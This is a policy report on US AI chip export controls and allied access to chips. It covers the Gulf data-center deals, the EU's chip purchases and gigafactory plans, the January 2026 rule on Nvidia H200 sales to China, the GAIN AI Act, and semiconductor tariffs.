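The Commerce Department said in November 2025 that G42 and Humain would have to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which it did not list. In its Qatar announcement a year later, the department mentioned rules on physical access, remote access and checking customers' identities, and said that earlier deals in the region contained similar requirements.

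The published limits on Chinese companies are stricter for owning chips than for using them remotely. Any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China still needs a license to receive AI chips in the Emirates. Covington says remote access may require a license if the supplier knows that someone will use the chips to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A Chinese company training an ordinary commercial model on G42's chips would apparently fall outside this restriction. Whether G42 may accept such a customer therefore depends on unpublished security conditions.

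### The case for building in the Gulf

Supporters of the deals want the Gulf's money and electricity, and they want other countries to build on American technology. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a memo for the Middle East Institute, Soliman (2026) calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy" and argues that setting security standards now will encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese.

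G42 may help spread American technology further. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive described AI services as a possible export for the UAE. Customers in other countries would then be using American chips, although G42 would also compete with American cloud companies for those customers.

Huawei's attempt to sell chips to the Emirates shows that the competition is real. But Huawei makes too few chips to have supplied a campus of this size soon, so the argument about market share applies mainly to the years after 2026.

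The energy argument is stronger. If the campus reaches 5 gigawatts, it will have more capacity than CSIS counted in India's planned data centers, excluding the proposed Gujarat campus. But a shortage of American electricity does not necessarily justify building in the Gulf, because Australia, Canada and Norway also have large-scale power.

The value of the promised investment is harder to judge. If the Emirates match their own data centers with spending on American ones, each expansion in Abu Dhabi also adds compute in the United States. But some of that money might have come anyway, since BIS says Emirati direct investment in the United States already exceeds $1 trillion.

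### The case against

The main objection to the agreements, which defenders of the Diffusion Rule had already raised, is that strategic computing would move to countries with different interests. Carnegie warned in May 2025 that overly generous deals with a few Gulf partners would also use up Washington's leverage. It wanted the United States to require Gulf governments to stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductor companies if they wanted chips. The Commerce Department's announcements and the July rule contain no such commitment.

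The amount of compute is still modest by American standards. Even Humain's full 600,000 chips, if they were GB300s, would equal about 2.3 million H100s, or a tenth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. The objection would become much stronger if the Gulf states built everything they have announced, because Washington can refuse to sell more chips to a government that changes sides but cannot easily get back the ones already there.

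The data centers are also within range of Iran. ServerNews reported that Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and affected another in Bahrain, and that Iran threatened to destroy Stargate UAE. Combs (2026), in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, reports that Nvidia remained committed to the region in October. But an attack on one very large campus could disable far more compute than an attack on a smaller site.

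The July rule replaces advance control over diversion with monitoring after delivery. BIS could previously refuse or limit a shipment to G42 by denying a license. Now it has to notice a problem after the chips arrive, or wait until G42's approval expires. BIS expected the whole rule to save it only about 50 license applications a year, a small benefit compared with the control it gave up.

BIS replies that the Emirates have their own trade controls and that it has an export control officer in the country who works with the authorities. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, also rejected the criticism, calling some of the commentary "inaccurate" and arguing that the upgrade would strengthen security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His argument has some merit, because inspectors can watch a few very large sites more easily than hundreds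 of small buyers. Remote access is probably the more serious risk, since counting the chips in a building does not show who is using them.

Critics also question whether American officials were bargaining in the national interest. MGX used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. After BIS promised MGX favorable treatment, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). ServerNews reports that investors from the region, including Emiratis, had announced plans to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial for $500 million. The Emirates' help in the war is a plausible reason for the decision, and these connections don't prove that anyone bought it. But the security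 terms aren't public, so outsiders can't judge whether Washington got a good bargain.

### Compared with treaty allies

Under the rules BIS was enforcing in July 2026, most treaty allies had better terms than any Gulf state. The table adds the November terms for Qatar.

| Buyer | License needed for AI chips? | Published limit on quantity |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No | None |
| Microsoft in the Emirates | No | None |
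| G42 in the Emirates | No, until April 6, 2027 | None |
| MGX in the Emirates | Yes, with favorable review | None |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Yes | 35,000 GB300s or equivalent in the first approval |
| QAI in Qatar | Yes | 100,000 advanced chips through 2028 |

The German company does not have to match its purchases with investments in the United States or become American to keep its access. Even with A:5 status, the Emirates have fewer rights than other members of the group. Buyers in other A:5 countries can generally use a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers many military and industrial goods, but in the Emirates only approved organizations can use it.

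The Diffusion Rule would have limited Poland to about 50,000 H100s without a special agreement. Ten months after BIS published the rule, the Trump administration approved more than twice that much compute for G42, an Emirati company. Poland no longer had a limit by then, so it had not lost any chips to G42.

Poland, India and Israel had complained about their place in the 2025 tiers, not about the later Gulf agreements. On November 30, 2026, a week after the Qatar deal, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Qatar, which has a smaller population, may receive up to 300,000 by 2028, though two-thirds of those are for American operators.

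## The European Union: buying American chips and building its own

The Gulf states had to bargain for chips they could not otherwise import. Companies in the European Union can generally buy AI chips without an American license, but they depend on a policy that Washington has changed twice since January 2025. The EU has responded by promising to buy more American chips and spending money to reduce its dependence on them.

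### How the tiers split the single market

The European Parliament (2025) lists the 17 EU members in the AI Diffusion Rule's middle group as Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and all 13 countries that have joined the EU since 2004.

In the EU's single market, a company from one member state can set up in another on equal terms, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiates trade policy for all 27 members. The American rule did not account for either arrangement. Its limits depended partly on where a company had its headquarters, so the easiest way for a growing Polish AI company to avoid them would have been to move its headquarters west.

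The Baltic foreign ministers warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" in the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reports researchers' fears that the US export controls could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers.

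The Commission replied the day BIS published the rule. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that it was in America's own economic and security interest for the EU to buy advanced chips "without limitations." The two commissioners had raised their concerns with the Biden administration and looked forward to talking to the next one, and they did not threaten retaliation. Waiting was probably the best option, since a new president would take office a week later. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later.

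### The chip clauses of the trade deal

Chips came up again in the tariff negotiations. President Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached a political agreement at Turnberry, Scotland, on July 27, 2025, and the two sides published the details on August 21. In the main bargain, the United States agreed to cap its tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent, and the EU agreed to end its tariffs on American industrial goods.

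In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the EU says it "intends" to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centers. It also "plans" to align its technology security rules with American ones to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern." In return, the United States "will endeavour to facilitate" the chip exports once the EU has adopted those rules. The same paragraph covers European purchases of American energy, and a later one adds a general agreement to cooperate on export controls.

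The United States "commits" to the tariff ceiling, but the framework uses weaker verbs for chips, and neither side commits to anything on them. The German Marshall Fund points out that the framework as a whole is not legally binding.

Von der Leyen said American chips would power Europe's planned AI data centers and "help the U.S. to maintain their technology edge," according to Export Compliance Daily (2025), a trade newsletter. Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, expected the purchases to give Europe a "steady supply."

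Pablo Chavez, a technology policy specialist writing for CEPA, was less impressed because the EU had not said who would buy the chips, how many, or by when. He could find only about $26 billion in planned European spending on AI computing centers, much of it for buildings and operations. He also thought the security clause could in effect bring back the tiers if Washington approved European data centers one by one and inspected them afterward. EUbusiness objected that Washington would set the standards and Europe would adapt to them.

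The American promise was worth little in August 2025. BIS had stopped enforcing the tiers in May, so few exports still needed facilitating. The promise would mainly have helped Europe by protecting it against future restrictions, but the wording does not guarantee that protection. President Trump threatened to restrict chip exports to Europe while the final terms were still open. As of July 2026, however, site-by-site approvals had not become the general rule, and a German company could still import AI chips without a license.

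### What the two sides have carried out

The tariff side of the deal advanced slowly. EU negotiators settled the implementing text on May 20, 2026, before a deadline after which Trump had threatened higher tariffs (Bloomberg's *EU Expedites Start of US Trade Deal in Bow to Trump Demand* (2026)). The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval on June 25, according to SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026).

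The EU's chip purchases appear to be well behind the pace needed to reach $40 billion by the end of 2028, the deadline for its energy purchases. The chip clause has no deadline, but meeting that one would require about $1 billion a month. *One Year Since Turnberry* (Evenett, 2026) uses American customs data to compare the first nine months of the deal with the same months a year earlier. American exports of integrated circuits to the EU rose from $2.0 billion to $3.2 billion. At the latter pace, about $0.36 billion a month, the purchases would take more than nine years.

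Evenett treats the $3.2 billion as an upper limit because the customs category includes many chips that have nothing to do with AI. But the figure only covers chips shipped from the United States. It excludes a server shipped from a Taiwanese factory to Finland, even if Nvidia sold the chips inside. The data show that direct American shipments are small, but Europe may still be buying many American-designed chips. The joint statement does not define a "US AI chip," and it is unclear whether chips that Microsoft installs in its own German data centers would count.

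The June legislation implements the tariff commitments, but Evenett's review mentions no new European rules on chip security. The Commission would have trouble delivering such rules alone, because export controls are largely a national power in the EU. The Dutch government, for example, decides on licenses for ASML's machines.

In the most concrete follow-up, the Commission signed letters of intent with the American chip designers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, the letters should give the builders of Europe's new AI data centers "seamless access" to hardware.

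### The AI gigafactories

The European Commission opened bidding on July 30, 2026, for up to seven data centers called AI gigafactories. They would be much larger than the 19 existing "AI factories," which are attached to European supercomputers.

Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum number of chips per site, and the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform gives the maximum EU contributions:

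| | Four medium sites | Three large sites | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips per site | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 in total |
| EU money per site, phase one | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion in total |
| EU money per site, phase two | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion in total |

Member states must at least match the EU's contribution, which would bring public funding to about €10 billion. The Commission expects another €20 billion from private investors.

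Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU and the member states promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than paying for its construction. The EU's share of this promise cannot exceed 17 percent of the cost of the site's computing equipment. Private investors have to raise the money up front, but they can count on part of their future revenue.

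Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which the member states have yet to agree on. This affects how many chips the sites will have. In phase one, a medium site has to match Europe's most powerful AI factory, which has about 25,000 advanced chips, judging by the size requirements. A large site should reach up to twice that number. All seven sites together would then start with roughly 250,000 chips, well under half of the planned total.

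Bids were due on November 12, but the EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline to December 3 for the large sites and February 4, 2027 for the medium ones, to give governments time to finish their budget procedures. Each site has up to 18 months after signing to begin operating, so the first may not open until the second half of 2028.

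Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reports that the gigafactories would more than double the EU's total compute, but that the chips will still come from America. Bidders may buy from any supplier in Europe or a like-minded country, and may set aside part of their orders for European start-ups, but no European company can yet fill an order for 100,000 leading AI chips. The 600,000 chips would equal the number that Humain alone has said it wants to buy for Saudi Arabia, and about a tenth of the number that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

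The plan also shows how much the tiers could have restricted Europe. Eighteen member states have signed up to buy computing time together, and ten of them were in the middle group. A gigafactory with 100,000 GB300s would have a TPP of about 6 billion, more than seven times Poland's basic allocation under the rule and more than a Polish company could have installed there by 2027 even with validated status. In 2025, a Polish deputy minister correctly said that the country was using less than a tenth of its limit, but a single project of this size would have exceeded it.

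It is less certain who will use the gigafactories. The tender allows large American cloud companies to become major early customers, apparently because European demand may not fill the sites at first. Open Future notes that the services these companies run there may fall outside the site's sovereignty conditions. A gigafactory rented mostly to Microsoft or Amazon would count as European compute because of its location, but American companies would control much of its use. European public authorities would still keep the share they had paid for.

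### The Technological Sovereignty Package and the Chips Act 2.0

The Commission published a broader plan, the Technological Sovereignty Package, on June 3, 2026. Von der Leyen said that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies behind its hospitals, power grids and services, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026).

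The package contains two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, and two non-binding strategies on open-source software and energy. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists the headline sums: an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centers by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and gigafactories. The Commission does not have most of this money and hopes to attract it from governments and investors.

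The Chips Act 2.0 would replace a 2023 law that was meant to double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20 percent by 2030. The share is still below 10 percent. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) credits the first law with more than €52 billion in public and private commitments to production facilities, along with five pilot lines for testing new technology. But it concedes that "sovereignty has not yet materially improved," partly because companies delayed or abandoned major projects. The best-known case was Intel's cancellation of a €30 billion plant in Magdeburg, Germany.

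For AI chips, the most important part of the new proposal is a plan for the EU's first plant that combines leading-edge manufacturing with advanced packaging. The Commission suggests pilot production between 2030 and 2033. Other measures would help chip designers, speed up permits and let public buyers consider security of supply as well as price.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), last updated on October 28, still treats the act as a proposal, and the Parliament and the Council both have to approve it. The act's funding also depends heavily on the next EU budget. On November 5, ESIA, the European chip industry association, asked for dedicated semiconductor money in that budget, beyond the measures in the act (ESIA's *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026)).

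### What Europe can and cannot replace

The EU is strongest at the beginning of the chip supply chain, where ASML and its German suppliers build lithography machines. It is weakest in the middle, where it has no leading AI chip designer and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometers, including AI chips.

The gigafactories could replace some of the compute that Europeans now rent from American cloud companies. If Washington stopped new exports, the chips already in Europe would keep working, at least for a while. But AI chips age quickly, so each gigafactory would need new ones every few years, and building more gigafactories increases Europe's need for American chips.

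The planned plant could eventually replace some Taiwanese manufacturing, but it would come too late for the first gigafactories and would need a competitive chip design to manufacture. If Nvidia were the main customer, Europe would gain a safer place to manufacture but would still depend on an American design. High-bandwidth memory would presumably still come from South Korea. American machines in the plant could also bring its most advanced chips under the foreign direct product rule, which would give Washington some control over their export even if the design were European.

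ASML gives Europe leverage over the chip supply chain, but it doesn't give Europe its own supply of chips. If the Netherlands blocked ASML's sales to TSMC, this would eventually hurt Nvidia's supply as well as the supply of chips Europe wants to buy. The decision would rest with the Dutch government rather than the European Commission, and ASML itself depends on light sources from San Diego. Europe's leverage is therefore most useful for deterring Washington from starting a dispute.

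### Autonomy or a stronger shared supply chain?

Critics of American restrictions see European policy as a warning that if Washington treats allies as risks, they will pay to build alternatives and American companies will lose customers. The Commission's proposal partly supports this view. It warns that regions without strong chip industries may come to depend on components that others "may restrict or condition."

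American restrictions probably strengthened a policy that Europe would have pursued anyway. The Commission proposed the first Chips Act in February 2022, before the United States restricted AI chip exports, and did so mainly because of the chip shortage during the pandemic. The new proposal also cites the supply disruption around Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands.

Direct American chip exports to the EU rose by about 60 percent in Evenett's comparison, and the gigafactories should bring large new orders. Any loss of chip sales is more likely in the 2030s, if European designers have products to sell by then. American cloud companies could lose business sooner, unless they become the gigafactories' biggest customers.

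The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?* argues that no country can make everything itself, and that Europe should invest its limited money in the parts of the shared supply chain where foreign companies already need European suppliers, such as equipment and research. European carmakers mostly use older kinds of chips, so a leading-edge plant might struggle to find local customers. On this view, better ASML machines would help TSMC and Nvidia while making Europe harder to cut off.

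The Commission wants Europe to buy American chips and also build its own. It signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain partnership, three weeks after publishing its sovereignty package, and presented the two as compatible. They are compatible as long as Europe spends its money on things the alliance lacks, such as manufacturing outside Taiwan, but would conflict if it started reserving its market for its own suppliers. ESIA is already worried about similar restrictions in research, and has asked the EU not to impose rigid limits on how companies share technology within their own international groups.

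The German Marshall Fund's strategy would cost less and probably do more for chip supply this decade. But it relies on Washington continuing to value what Europe contributes. Poland and the Baltic states had reason to doubt that in January 2025, when neither their EU membership nor ASML's place in the supply chain got them the same terms as Germany.

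## Who is served first when chips are scarce

A German company does not need an American license to buy AI chips, but it still has to wait for Nvidia to deliver them. When chips are scarce, the US government can affect allies' access without restricting exports to them, by deciding whose orders a chipmaker must fill first. The Senate voted for such a rule in October 2025, and the Trump administration adopted a milder one in January 2026.

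### Why supply is limited

Nvidia needs three scarce inputs to finish an AI chip: time on TSMC's most advanced production lines, advanced packaging, and high-bandwidth memory. A shortage of any one delays the chip, so spare packaging capacity doesn't help if the memory has sold out.

New plants take years to build. SK Hynix broke ground in August 2026 on a $4 billion plant in Indiana that will package high-bandwidth memory, but it doesn't expect mass production there until the second half of 2029 (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). Until then, buyers will mostly be dividing up what existing plants can make, including an estimated 5.9 million Nvidia AI chips in 2026.

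Older chips use some of the same inputs as newer ones. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and one large piece of silicon, while a GB300 has 288 gigabytes and two pieces of about that size. A GB300 therefore uses roughly as much material as two H200s but, by CSIS's conversion, has the computing power of almost four.

About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to mainland China in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Their memory and silicon would be enough for about 300,000 GB300s, the number of chips Washington has promised to authorize for Qatar through 2028. China would gain 600,000 H100-equivalents from the stockpile, while other buyers would go without about 1.1 million. The comparison is rough because the two chips use different versions of TSMC's process and different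 packaging, and Nvidia may have had some H200s in stock already. Still, making an older chip for China can clearly deprive other buyers of more compute than China gains.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which data moves between the processor and its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are under both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are over them.

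The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a seller wants to ship H200s to China directly from Taiwan, or to a Chinese company's data center in a third country.

Three of the conditions concern supply. The applicant has to certify or show that:

- the sale will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer for any of the company's advanced chips, allowing for normal delivery times;
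- the sale will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States;
- exports of the chip to China and Macau will total no more than half of what the company has shipped to users in the United States.

The exporter must also have an independent American laboratory test a sample of each shipment, and must describe how the Chinese buyer will keep out military users, including remote ones.

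The first condition covers all of a company's advanced chips, so Nvidia could not sell H200s to Alibaba if this delayed an American company's GB300s. The second condition is hard to check because it depends on what a factory would have made without the Chinese order. It also mentions only foundry capacity, so if Nvidia used scarce memory for Chinese orders, that would break the rule only if it delayed an American order.

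The limit of one half is looser than it looks because the regulation counts every chip the company has shipped to American customers since the product went on sale in the United States. Suppose a company has delivered one million H200s to Americans since launch, but only 100,000 in the past year because most customers now want something newer. It can export 500,000 to China, whereas a limit based on the past year's deliveries would allow only 50,000. If it has already exported 400,000, its next license can cover another 100,000. The American total never goes down, so Chinese buyers could take a chip's entire current production if enough had already been sold in the United States.

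Nvidia could export 600,000 H200s under this rule only if it had already shipped at least 1.2 million to American users.

### Whose orders the rule protects

The rule protects "customers in the United States for end use in the United States." It says nothing about allied buyers. Suppose Nvidia can deliver every order in the normal three months, but accepting a large Chinese order would push one other delivery back to six. Whether the Chinese sale can go ahead depends on whose delivery is late:

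| Delayed order | Does the delay block the sale to China? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, for a data center in Texas | Yes |
| A German company's American subsidiary, for a data center in Texas | Apparently yes |
| Microsoft, for a data center in Germany | No |
| A German company, for a data center in Germany | No |

A rule that protects only American orders may be worse for allies than opening sales to China with no supply conditions. A chipmaker that wants to serve China without delaying American orders can take the capacity from European, Japanese and Gulf orders, which would have no protection, including those for the EU's gigafactories.

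Nvidia has commercial reasons not to treat allied customers badly. They buy its newest chips and will probably still be allowed to buy the next generation, while sales to China depend on two governments. But Nvidia's judgment could change if Chinese buyers offered more. BIS could extend the protection by adding partner countries to the phrase about American customers, although it would then have to check many more order books.

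### What has been sold

Under the new policy, Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve Nvidia H200 sales to China faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By May, Washington had cleared sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

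The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could import a limited number of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should run those models on Chinese processors where possible. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

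Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. If each H200 cost $25,000 to $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 of them, far fewer than the reported stockpile in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have sold the rest in other quarters, or Reuters's two unnamed sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

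If the estimate is right, as many chips sit unused in Hong Kong as the EU plans to install in all its gigafactories, which is a poor outcome for everyone. The supply conditions have also barely been tested, because Beijing's limits kept Chinese purchases low.

Chinese demand has partly moved to chips the rule does not cover. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. These cards are weak enough to export under existing controls, so the promise to serve Americans first does not apply to them. They presumably don't use high-bandwidth memory, as graphics cards rarely do, but they still take up manufacturing capacity.

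### The GAIN AI Act

On October 9, 2025, the Senate passed a defense bill that included the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, sponsored by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren. The act would have required any company seeking a license to sell advanced chips to a "country of concern" to certify that it had offered the chips to American buyers first and had no backlog of American orders, according to Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips*. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* counts about two dozen countries of concern, including China.

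Under this right of first refusal, if Nvidia wanted to sell 50,000 chips to a Chinese cloud company, it would first have had to advertise them publicly to American buyers for at least 15 business days, according to ExecutiveGov. If American companies and universities asked for 20,000, Nvidia would have had to sell them those before exporting the other 30,000. It also could not have offered the Chinese company a better price, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*.

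Early descriptions of the bill alarmed allies' supporters more than later ones did. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* described the September 2025 draft as putting American buyers ahead of all foreign buyers, including allies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, also described it at the time as covering sales "abroad" (MacKenzie, in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*). After the Senate vote, the group described it as covering sales to countries of concern (MacKenzie, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*).

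Under the later description, a German company would not have had to wait for Americans to turn down chips meant for it. But it would have had no priority over Chinese buyers, so it could not have claimed chips meant for them the way an American university could.

The bill might have helped allies indirectly. It would have given first refusal to "United States persons," presumably including Microsoft when it bought chips for a data center in Germany. The January rule, by contrast, protects only the supply of chips for use in the United States.

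The House left the measure out of its defense bill, and Congress dropped it from the final act in December 2025. The administration, which had opposed the measure, then put a milder version into the January rule. Exporters now have to certify that American supply is sufficient, but they don't have to advertise the chips or meet any condition on price.

Banks then got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's next defense bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Unlike the GAIN AI Act, the original House version would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. Techkoll reports that the act is in the defense bill text released on December 8, alongside the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, and that Bloomberg expected Congress to adopt new export controls within days.

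### Is there really a shortage?

Much of the argument over the GAIN AI Act concerned whether American customers were waiting for chips. Banks said the bill simply stopped exports to China and other adversaries while Americans had unmet demand, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that because supply was limited, every advanced chip sold abroad was one Americans could not use.

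The arithmetic in Carson's argument is correct, but it applies equally to a chip sold to Germany. If the aim is only to maximize American compute, allies are competitors for chips just as China is. The case for treating allies differently from China has to rest on what they contribute, such as Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory.

Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*. The sponsors' evidence included a 2025 comment from Nvidia suggesting that its older chips had sold out. Nvidia later explained that cloud companies had rented out the chips they owned, which did not mean it was unable to fill new orders.

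That reply weakens the case against the bill. If Nvidia can fill every American order on time, giving Americans first refusal requires little more than three weeks' notice and some paperwork. The bill would block many sales only if Americans really were waiting for chips. A better objection is that American companies could abuse the process by claiming chips they didn't need to keep them from Chinese competitors.

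Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) calls the bill a price control and, like CSIS, objects that it would cover less advanced chips as well as the best ones. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* compares the bill to the AI Diffusion Rule, since both would have had the government influence where chips went. But unlike the Diffusion Rule, whose caps applied whether or not anyone else wanted the chips, the GAIN AI Act would have held back a sale only if an American buyer wanted them.

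David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, urged senators to drop the bill. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* reports that the administration thought it would hinder global sales of American chips and conflict with recent deals on sales to China. Sacks also warned that China was quickly becoming less dependent on American chips, and he wanted American companies to sell more, especially to allies. His point about allies is a good objection to the September draft but not to a bill limited to countries of concern. Huawei can make so little compute that a few weeks' delay would hardly have lost Nvidia the world market in 2026.

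Microsoft, which buys very large numbers of chips, supported the bill. It would have gained first refusal on chips meant for Chinese cloud companies, while Nvidia would have lost some freedom to choose its customers. Both companies' positions match their commercial interests, so they are weak evidence of whether the bill would have helped national security.

### A tariff on chips that pass through

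The administration also wanted a share of the money from sales to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government taxes the chips as they enter the United States instead. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January rule requires the chips to go to the United States for testing and be exported from there.

*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a proclamation published in the Federal Register, put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips starting January 15. It exempts chips for American data centers, research, repairs, startups, public bodies, and most consumer and industrial uses. It also rules out drawback, the refund importers can normally claim when they re-export goods. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*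 therefore describes it as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States. The tariff on the $2.4 billion that Nvidia sold to China in one quarter would be about $600 million if the customs value equaled the sale price.

An allied buyer usually avoids the tariff because a server can ship directly from Taiwan to Germany. But if a company imports chips to build a server in Texas for a Canadian data center, it appears to owe the tariff under the proclamation's wording. The commerce secretary can exempt uses that strengthen American manufacturing, and this use might qualify. Without an exemption, the tariff encourages companies to build allies' servers outside the United States.

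The tariff should give allies a small advantage by making Chinese sales less profitable, but Chinese buyers may be willing to absorb it. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, or about $920,000, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Washington also collects revenue from the Chinese sales but not from sales to Germany, which gives it an additional reason to approve the Chinese ones.

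The exemption for American data centers may not last. The commerce secretary had until July 1 to report on the market so that the president could reconsider the exemption, but according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, the department had not published anything by late August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimated that ending the exemption would cost the American economy about $90 billion a year and lead companies to cancel, delay or move roughly $450 billion of planned capacity. Some of that capacity might go to allied countries, which would work against the policy's aim of building up American industry.

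### The threat to Taiwanese and Korean producers

Allied chipmakers are more worried about the next stage. The January proclamation proposes much broader chip tariffs once trade talks end, with discounts for companies that invest in American production. These tariffs could affect a great deal of trade, because the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs.

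Taiwan has negotiated a partial exemption from the U.S. chip tariff. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan will guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit. In return, a company building an American plant can import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the tariff. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

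If TSMC were building a US plant designed to make 100,000 wafers a year, it could import 250,000 duty-free during construction. Afterward it could import 150,000 and make 100,000 in the United States, so the total it could sell there without paying the tariff would stay the same. The formula lets TSMC keep its American customers while moving part of its production for them to the United States.

South Korea's position is less secure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that a broad tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). The Korea Daily's *US semiconductor tariffs* (2026) reports that he warned Samsung and SK Hynix specifically. In early December, President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300 percent on companies that don't set up production in the United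 States.

American trade officials have also accused South Korea of building too many chip plants. They proposed a 15 percent tariff on Korean goods that could rise to 25 percent, and noted that two Korean companies have more than 70 percent of the world market for DRAM, the kind of memory that includes high-bandwidth memory. President Lee Jae Myung replied that the problem was a shortage of chips, not a glut (Faisal, 2026, *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout*). The proposed duties would not apply to chips, which fall under the separate tariff (안, 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*). But discouraging new Korean memory plants during a shortage would hurt American AI companies as well as allied ones.

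A broad tariff on Korean memory might also fail to make Korean companies pay. When memory is scarce, Samsung and SK Hynix can probably pass much of the cost on to American customers, who have few other suppliers.

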